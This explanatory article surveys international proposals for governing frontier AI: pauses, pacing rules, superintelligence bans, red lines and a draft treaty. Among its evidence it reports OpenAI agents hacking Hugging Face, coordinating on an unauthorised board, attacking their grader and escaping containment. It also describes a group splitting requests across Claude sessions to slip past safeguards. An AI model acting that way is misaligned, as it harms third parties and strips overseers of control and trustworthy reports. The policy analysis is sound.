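# International proposals for governing frontier AI risk: slowdowns, bans and shared threat assessment

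## The risks at issue and the forms an international agreement can take

International governance of frontier AI covers proposals, talks and agreements for governments to jointly limit or monitor the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, researchers, heads of AI companies, campaigners and some governments have called on states to slow or pause development, ban superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, or assess the dangers together. These calls became much more urgent in 2026, and that September company heads took them to the UN Security Council.

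Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A few US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. Chinese companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek are some months behind and largely release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, measures AI progress by how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete. Anthropic's best model managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. This length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

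Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. The largest training runs need big data centres with specialised chips, so an outsider can estimate compute more easily than capability. Several proposals therefore apply only above a compute threshold, a set number of training operations such as 10^26.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used the company's Claude models to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. It split the work across many sessions so that no single conversation revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group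 test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but by then the group had an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

Most proposals about misuse focus on biological weapons, where the public evidence is thinner. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases from the same Anthropic document, all involving researchers doing advanced biology with possible weapons uses. The company withheld their names, their countries and the organisms involved, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases are evidence that people with relevant training hid their purpose to get a model's help, but not that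 anyone has built a weapon with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It adds that it is still hard to tell how much material obstacles hold novices back.

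Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, based on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this.

The closest real case so far came to light the following summer. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated it with a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports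 more than 70,000 messages on the board. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident also fell short of the definition, since it ended and outsiders could study what had happened. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei heads a rival company and gives no calculation for this forecast. The incident supports the narrower but still serious claim that agents can organise among themselves to do things no operator asked for. Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents have happened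 across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Recursive self-improvement and the question of timing

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which in turn speeds up further progress. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and wrote in June 2026 that the field had not reached that point. AI already does part of this work, according to the company's own figures. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. A model achieved a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and a newer one achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times.

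Somebody else set the goal in these tasks, and the natural objection is that choosing the goal is the part of research that counts. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that doubts persist. Anthropic has weaker evidence that AI can choose research goals. Its agents did run one open-ended safety project and closed 97% of a performance gap, of which two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The company replies that most progress in AI comes from routine trial and error, so automating only that part would still make development compound. By September 2026 Amodei had gone further, writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was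 helping to build its successors.

If an international agreement sets a limit based on the models available during negotiations, the limit may be obsolete before it applies, because diplomacy rarely moves as fast as AI development. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, their expert group is still debating whether new regulation is needed.

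The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before they understand a risk may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for proof may leave them defenceless when the harm occurs. Faster progress worsens this dilemma because it leaves less time to gather evidence.

### Why national law may not be enough

Harm from AI crosses borders easily. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, an operator whose methods the company considers consistent with Russian state espionage used an American model against more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but a North African government authority lost over 300,000 national identity records. The victims' governments could not have regulated the model, but the United States could have. A strict rule in a developer's home country would protect victims everywhere, so cross-border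 harm alone does not establish the need for a treaty. The case for a treaty is stronger when developers in several countries offer similar models, because a malicious user can then choose a model from the country with the most permissive rules.

Competition is another argument for an international agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, since one that does may be overtaken. The signatories know this pressure firsthand from working at these companies, but its strength between governments is harder to judge and depends on what each believes the other will do.

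The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open-weight models, whose parameters have been published, cannot be recalled, have safeguards that are easier to remove, and can be run where no company monitors their use. It also credits them with large benefits for research and for users with few resources. Frontier capabilities soon appear in open models. According to measurements collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in May 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October. Britain's government AI institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

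Epoch AI found that one such model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, built working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. If those lags persist, a country that restricts only its own companies gains about half a year before an equivalent model can be downloaded from elsewhere.

### The legal forms

Governments that want to act together can choose among instruments of very different strength.

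| Form | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | When enough states, or the particular states its text names, have ratified | The other parties may suspend or end it; penalties only if the text provides them |
| Security Council decision | All UN member states | On adoption, with nine of 15 votes and no veto | The Council may impose sanctions or authorise force, by a new vote that is open to veto |
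| Political declaration | Nobody in law | When governments endorse it | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Technical standard | Organisations that adopt it, or whole industries where a law requires it | When the standards body publishes it, or on the date the law sets | Loss of certification; legal penalties only where a law requires the standard |
| Bilateral understanding | Two governments, and in law only if they make it a treaty | When both agree | The other side may stop complying |

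A treaty is the firmest of these forms and usually the slowest. It creates duties for states, which must then pass their own laws to bind companies. Its conditions for entry into force can also prevent it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. States can start sooner with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the hard limits to later protocols. They took this approach to the ozone layer in the 1980s, and *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects of doing the same for AI.

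The Security Council can move much faster, and can bind states that never agreed to the particular rule. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A resolution generally creates a duty where the Council "decides" that states must do something, but not where it "calls upon" them to do it. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, are both permanent members with a veto, so the Council cannot impose a limit on either country unless that country chooses not to veto it.

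States can agree on political declarations quickly because signing commits them to little. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China both endorsed, recognised particular safety risks at the AI frontier but restricted nothing. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its first resolution on AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors. Tech Brew's *The UN just passed its first resolution on AI* (2024) notes that the text was non-binding and had little means of enforcement. Diplomats sometimes treat a declaration as a serious alternative to law. In the talks on autonomous weapons, according to SIPRI, the two options are a "politically binding" agreement, meaning a public pledge without legal force, and a new, legally binding protocol.

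A technical standard sets out how to do or measure something, such as how to count the operations in a training run. Standards seldom restrict development by themselves, but a treaty that relies on a compute threshold would need a standard for measuring compute, or its parties would soon disagree about who had exceeded the threshold.

Bilateral understandings involve the fewest governments and can be very narrow. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 let leaders reach each other in a crisis but did not limit any weapons. In a footnote to his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's similar move to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Bilateral understandings leave out every other country, which matters less while two countries have nearly all the frontier developers and more as open-weight models spread.

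### Four questions to put to any proposal

The legal form settles only part of what an agreement would do. A binding treaty may contain almost no limits, and an informal understanding may contain a strict one. It helps to ask the same things of each proposal:

1. What does it restrict? The object may be training above a compute threshold, the publication of parameters, one particular use, or the automation of AI research. Some proposals restrict nothing and only produce information, or, like the employees' statement, ask for tools that would make a later limit possible.
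2. Whom does it bind? A rule for US companies, a rule for the United States and China, and a rule for every state leave different gaps, and a rule for states still needs national laws to reach developers.
3. How do the parties check it? They may rely on each company's word, on evaluators inside the companies, on records of chips and data centres, or on foreign inspectors.
4. What triggers it, and what ends it? A limit may begin on a date, after an incident or when a model passes a capability test. It may lapse after some months or last until the parties agree that a condition has been met, in which case someone has to have the authority to decide that it has.

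## Slowing or pausing frontier development

People use "pause" and "slowdown" loosely for four different kinds of limit. A fixed-term pause stops a defined activity, such as training models above a certain size, until a set date. A conditional pause stops it until a condition is met, such as a developer showing that its safeguards work. In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately lower rate. Under a required wait between model generations, a company that finishes a new model must wait some weeks before using it to help build the next one.

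| Form | What it restricts | Whom it needs to bind | What the parties have to check | What starts and ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | A defined activity, usually large training runs | Every developer that could overtake the others in the meantime | Whether anyone is carrying on the activity | One date starts it and another ends it |
| Conditional pause | The same, or one company's work on one model | The same, or only the company that failed a test | The activity, and whether the developer has met the condition | An incident or a failed test starts it; a judgement that the condition is met ends it |
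| Slowdown | The rate at which models improve | All developers near the frontier | How fast capability is rising, or how much care each company takes | Open-ended unless the parties set a review |
| Required wait | One use of a new model, in research on its successor | Developers whose models are good enough to speed up AI research | What staff and agents inside the company use the model for | The end of training starts it; a number of days ends it |

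A fixed-term pause is the simplest to draft, but it ends on schedule even if safety has not improved. A conditional pause avoids that problem, but someone must decide whether the condition has been met. A slowdown requires an agreed measure of capability, which is itself a verification problem.

### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

The best-known call for a fixed-term pause is an open letter from March 2023, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on dangerous technologies. The signatories asked all AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use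 the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No leading lab announced such a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it kept extending GPT-4. In July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. The limit would also have been hard to apply, because it was defined by comparison with one model and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute that model took. Outsiders could not have told which training runs exceeded it. Company heads and politicians repeated the warning without adopting the pause. In May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and in November governments issued the Bletchley Declaration.

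The idea returned in a weaker form in June 2026, when Anthropic asked for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause but did not ask for one to begin. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first leading developer to openly ask for this. In television remarks reported by Quartz (2026), its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic acknowledged that a meaningful slowdown would need well-funded labs in several countries to agree, which the Council on Foreign Relations calls an extremely complex process of AI arms control.

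*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from AI company employees, made much the same request on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

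Of the four questions, the employees' request mainly concerns how parties would check compliance with a limit. It contains no restriction, binds nobody and has no trigger, which probably helps explain why two competing companies could both support it. A statement of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked more of the labs, calling on them to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, while state, federal and international action caught up.

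### Amodei's September plan

Eight days later Amodei argued that the slowing itself should begin. In his essay of 12 September, pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them reliably act as intended) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. This is a slowdown, and Amodei divides it into three steps that need progressively more parties:

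1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law in particular makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products.
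3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

A single country could impose the first step by law. The second is meant for democracies generally but could start among American companies alone. Only the third depends on China, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates.

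Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all wrote on social media that they agreed on the need for a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). The company heads agreed that development should be slower, which is much easier than agreeing on how much slower or who should slow down first.

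### The November rules and the 60-to-90-day wait

Amodei supplied some numbers on 30 November, in an outline for US legislation that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh sets out its five rules:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks every time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and not just at release. They also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties test the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
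- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the labs, much as bank supervisors do in some banks.
- **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days.
- **Capability thresholds.** A company may not train or deploy a model above a set level of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

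In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with the list unless he means a general halt. A regulator that blocks a training run until the developer fixes a fault imposes a conditional pause, as does a law that forbids training past a threshold until safety catches up. The plan therefore combines a required wait for all frontier developers with conditional pauses for those that fail a test.

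It is also stricter than what the company wanted in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have required developers to publish test results and regular risk reports and to engage at least one independent evaluator, and would have let federal law override state law on the safety functions it covered. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points, though he criticises much else in Amodei's essay.

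Congress could pass all five rules without the agreement of other governments. The rules would not apply to developers in China, so for them Amodei relies on tighter chip controls and the international coordination he proposed in September.

Anthropic has begun some of this on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it. The period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as ready to extend the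 delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by then, so the fixed-term pause could become a conditional one.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. The pause keeps new models from the public but does not by itself prevent Anthropic from developing them or using them internally.

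*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

### A hard case: OpenAI's halts of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice between the July hacking of Hugging Face and Amodei's second essay. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). This was a fixed-term pause, but a narrow one, since it did not cover other kinds of training.

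The September halt was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The halt did not cover less capable models or products already on sale. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

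This was a pause for the most capable models, with a complete stop lasting 11 days, but a slowdown for OpenAI as a whole, since other work could go on. For the industry it was neither, because the halt bound no other company. A treaty that required only "a pause after a serious incident" could be read in any of these ways, so a government could claim to have complied after stopping very little.

The pause is also hard to classify. An incident triggered it and stronger containment followed, which suggests it was conditional, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume. Under Amodei's November rules, a government or a licensed tester could have blocked the training.

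OpenAI's decision to stop evaluations as well as training has a drawback that the usual definitions omit, because developers use evaluations to find out whether a model is dangerous. But OpenAI had good reason to stop them. The agents involved in the July attack had escaped from a locked testing environment, Axios notes, so testing can itself be dangerous. Anthropic instead lets safety staff work with the new model from the start of its 14-day wait. A negotiator would need a rule that allows safety work to continue but stops even testing when containment has failed.

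### Is capability outrunning safety work?

The case for slowing down has three premises: that AI capability is advancing faster than safety work, that developers would use the extra time to close the gap, and that the downsides of delay are acceptable. Anyone who rejects one of them has reason to oppose a slowdown.

As evidence for the first claim, Amodei cites AI's growing role in building its own successors and the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's own conduct is further evidence. It has held back new models because its classifiers are not good enough, and it delayed pretraining mainly to secure its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve alignment. Parekh says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic would have had less reason to take all these steps at once if its safeguards were keeping up.

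The same figures support the objection that the gap might close without any limit on capability. Anthropic's models found many of those security issues, so faster AI also speeds up safety work. Mowshowitz grants that, apart from economic and social effects, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But the premise concerns the next models. AI can find software flaws quickly because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once found. It is much harder to confirm that a model has the goals its developers intended, and Amodei lists deception among current models' capabilities. AI help will probably close the security part of the gap sooner than the alignment part.

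Other critics accept that there is a gap but think slowing is too weak a response. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop. Amodei expects careful engineering to make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. An extra year helps a great deal if alignment is an engineering job that takes a known kind of effort, but it may change little if nobody yet knows how to do it, in which case the argument leads towards a ban with no end date.

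### What the extra time would buy

The standard objection to the 2023 letter was that nobody knew what to do with a six-month pause, and Amodei still agrees with that objection. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying because they misbehave in ways that matter. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

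A compulsory wait does not by itself make developers work on safety. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. No rule requires competitors to do the same, and a company could spend the wait preparing its next training run. The capability thresholds in the November plan address this problem better than the wait, because they let a developer proceed only once its safety work has improved.

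The wait may also provide much less time than Amodei wants. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because AI research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

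Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei asks for. If research continued on the older model, the delay would be a fraction of that. The 126-day figure comes from a single forecasting model and could be well off, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact number. A wait would have to be much longer, or restrict more than the newest model, to add a year by itself.

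Another objection is that if a pause stops large training runs while companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, the first model trained afterwards could be much more capable than the last one trained before. The length of tasks that models can complete has recently doubled every four months. If chips and methods improved fast enough to sustain that rate through a six-month pause, the next model would handle tasks nearly three times as long as its predecessor could, and safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study.

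This is a strong objection to a long pause on training alone, such as the one proposed in 2023. Supporters can reply that halting large experiments would also slow the discovery of better methods, so the jump would be smaller than calculated, and that governments could lift the limit in stages. The objection is weaker against a wait between model generations, because the company has already trained the new model and its safety staff can examine it before anyone uses it to build another.

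### What slowing would cost, and who would gain

Amodei's views are hard to reconcile with the claim that delay would do little harm. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, delaying them by a year would result in a great many deaths, as well as lost economic growth.

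The size of this loss depends on the form of the limit. Nobody would have to withdraw an existing model. A required wait forbids only research on a new model's successors, so a medical researcher could in principle use the new model from the first day. Patients would lose something later, when the successor arrived some months late. A pause on releases withholds the new model itself. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) rejects the supposed trade-off with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could indeed lead to a much longer halt than anyone now proposes, in which case caution would save time, but nobody can predict how governments would react.

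A company that delays mainly risks losing ground to competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a four-month delay that China did not match would use up at least a third of it.

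Critics who allege regulatory capture say Anthropic wants rules that protect its own position. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's plan "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial races but notes that Amodei's company was winning this race and preparing to go public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks obey their supervisors under threat of serious government penalties.

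Karpf was writing in September, and the November plan answers part of this criticism by giving testers the power to block training and releases. It also exempts companies far from the frontier, and a wait that applies only to significantly more capable models would hold back the leader more than a company catching up. The other rules are more likely to favour rich companies, because evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost a challenger near the frontier about as much as they cost Anthropic, and the challenger has less revenue to pay for them. Until Congress passes similar rules, Karpf's complaint about self-policing applies in full to Anthropic's own measures, which Amodei describes as experiments, not permanent commitments.

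## Banning superintelligence and other red lines

A pause ends unless someone extends it, while a prohibition continues until someone justifies lifting it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. If researchers learn nothing during a six-month pause, training restarts anyway, whereas a prohibition would stay in place. New medicines are under a similar prohibition, since a manufacturer must show a regulator that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Most other products can stay on sale until someone shows that they are dangerous.

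A prohibition puts the burden of proof on developers from the start, whereas a conditional pause usually begins only after an incident or a failed test has revealed a fault. Chinese and Western scientists took the first position in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). A red line is a use or behaviour that an agreement forbids outright. The scientists want developers to show that their systems will not cross one, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Nobody can yet prove how a frontier model will behave, so a strict reading of this rule would stop most frontier development.

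### The two open calls of 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". It has collected 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories include eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed.

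The wide range of signatories suggests that the idea appeals across party lines, but they did not have to agree on how to carry it out. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reads the statement as a default rule against taking any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under anything like present conditions. Mowshowitz thinks it useful to establish that many people hold this view, even without a specific policy.

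The first condition is a long way off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. The statement does not specify who decides when researchers have reached a consensus, or how to measure public buy-in. A government could use a referendum, an opinion poll or a vote in parliament, which might give different results.

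The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched a month earlier, is broader. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The lines would limit both what AI systems may do and what people may do with them, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The signatories left the choice of lines to governments, but an encyclopedia entry, *Global call for AI red lines*, lists their suggestions: lethal autonomous weapons, self-replicating AI systems and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. The entry adds other possible examples, including mass surveillance, social scoring, AI impersonation of people and the design of biological weapons.

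Red lines like these are easier to write into law than a ban on superintelligence. A government can prohibit AI systems from copying themselves onto other computers without first deciding whether those systems are more intelligent than people. But a ban on a behaviour applies only once a system behaves that way, unless developers must prove in advance that it will not. The signatories to the October statement want to stop superintelligent systems from existing.

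Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline, which is less than four weeks away. The closest they have come is a declaration that AI must stay under human control. A group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway, about a ninth of the UN's members, adopted it on 21 September 2026 (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

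### Miotti's case for acting before an accident

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has wanted a treaty since before either call was made. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, contains a draft treaty that would cap the compute of training runs worldwide. The draft borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In June 2026 the magazine Persuasion published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Headlines attribute it to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, but Miotti appears to be the author.

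In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The essay appeared two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Regulators usually learn from accidents, and aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes. That method works only if people are still in charge after the accident, and with superintelligence they might not be. The argument's weakness is that governments would have to make large sacrifices based on reasoning about systems that nobody has built. Events like the July attack make the reasoning more plausible, but they involved agents that people could still stop.

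ControlAI is also pursuing national bans. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a British supporter of such a ban, who warned that a superintelligence developed in the UK would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar laws. These laws would still be useful if a treaty followed, since a treaty needs national laws to bind companies. Until then, a ban in one country mostly gives developers a reason to train their models in another.

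### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most detailed national attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Congress has not passed it.

The definition changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. That could include models already on sale. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system able to plan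 and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

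A less prominent clause in the bill may matter more than its definition of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the clause lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. In November Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants an immediate halt to the most dangerous capabilities and singles out recursive self-improvement. Some supporters of a ban are therefore shifting their focus from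 superintelligence itself to the process that might produce it, which is already under way.

### A draft treaty in 15 articles

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their draft treaty would halt the advance of general AI, potentially for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

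Article I forbids the parties to build superintelligence or to allow activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the article adds a presumption that unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated intentions.

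Article III puts the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body does the daily work. Its director can tighten limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

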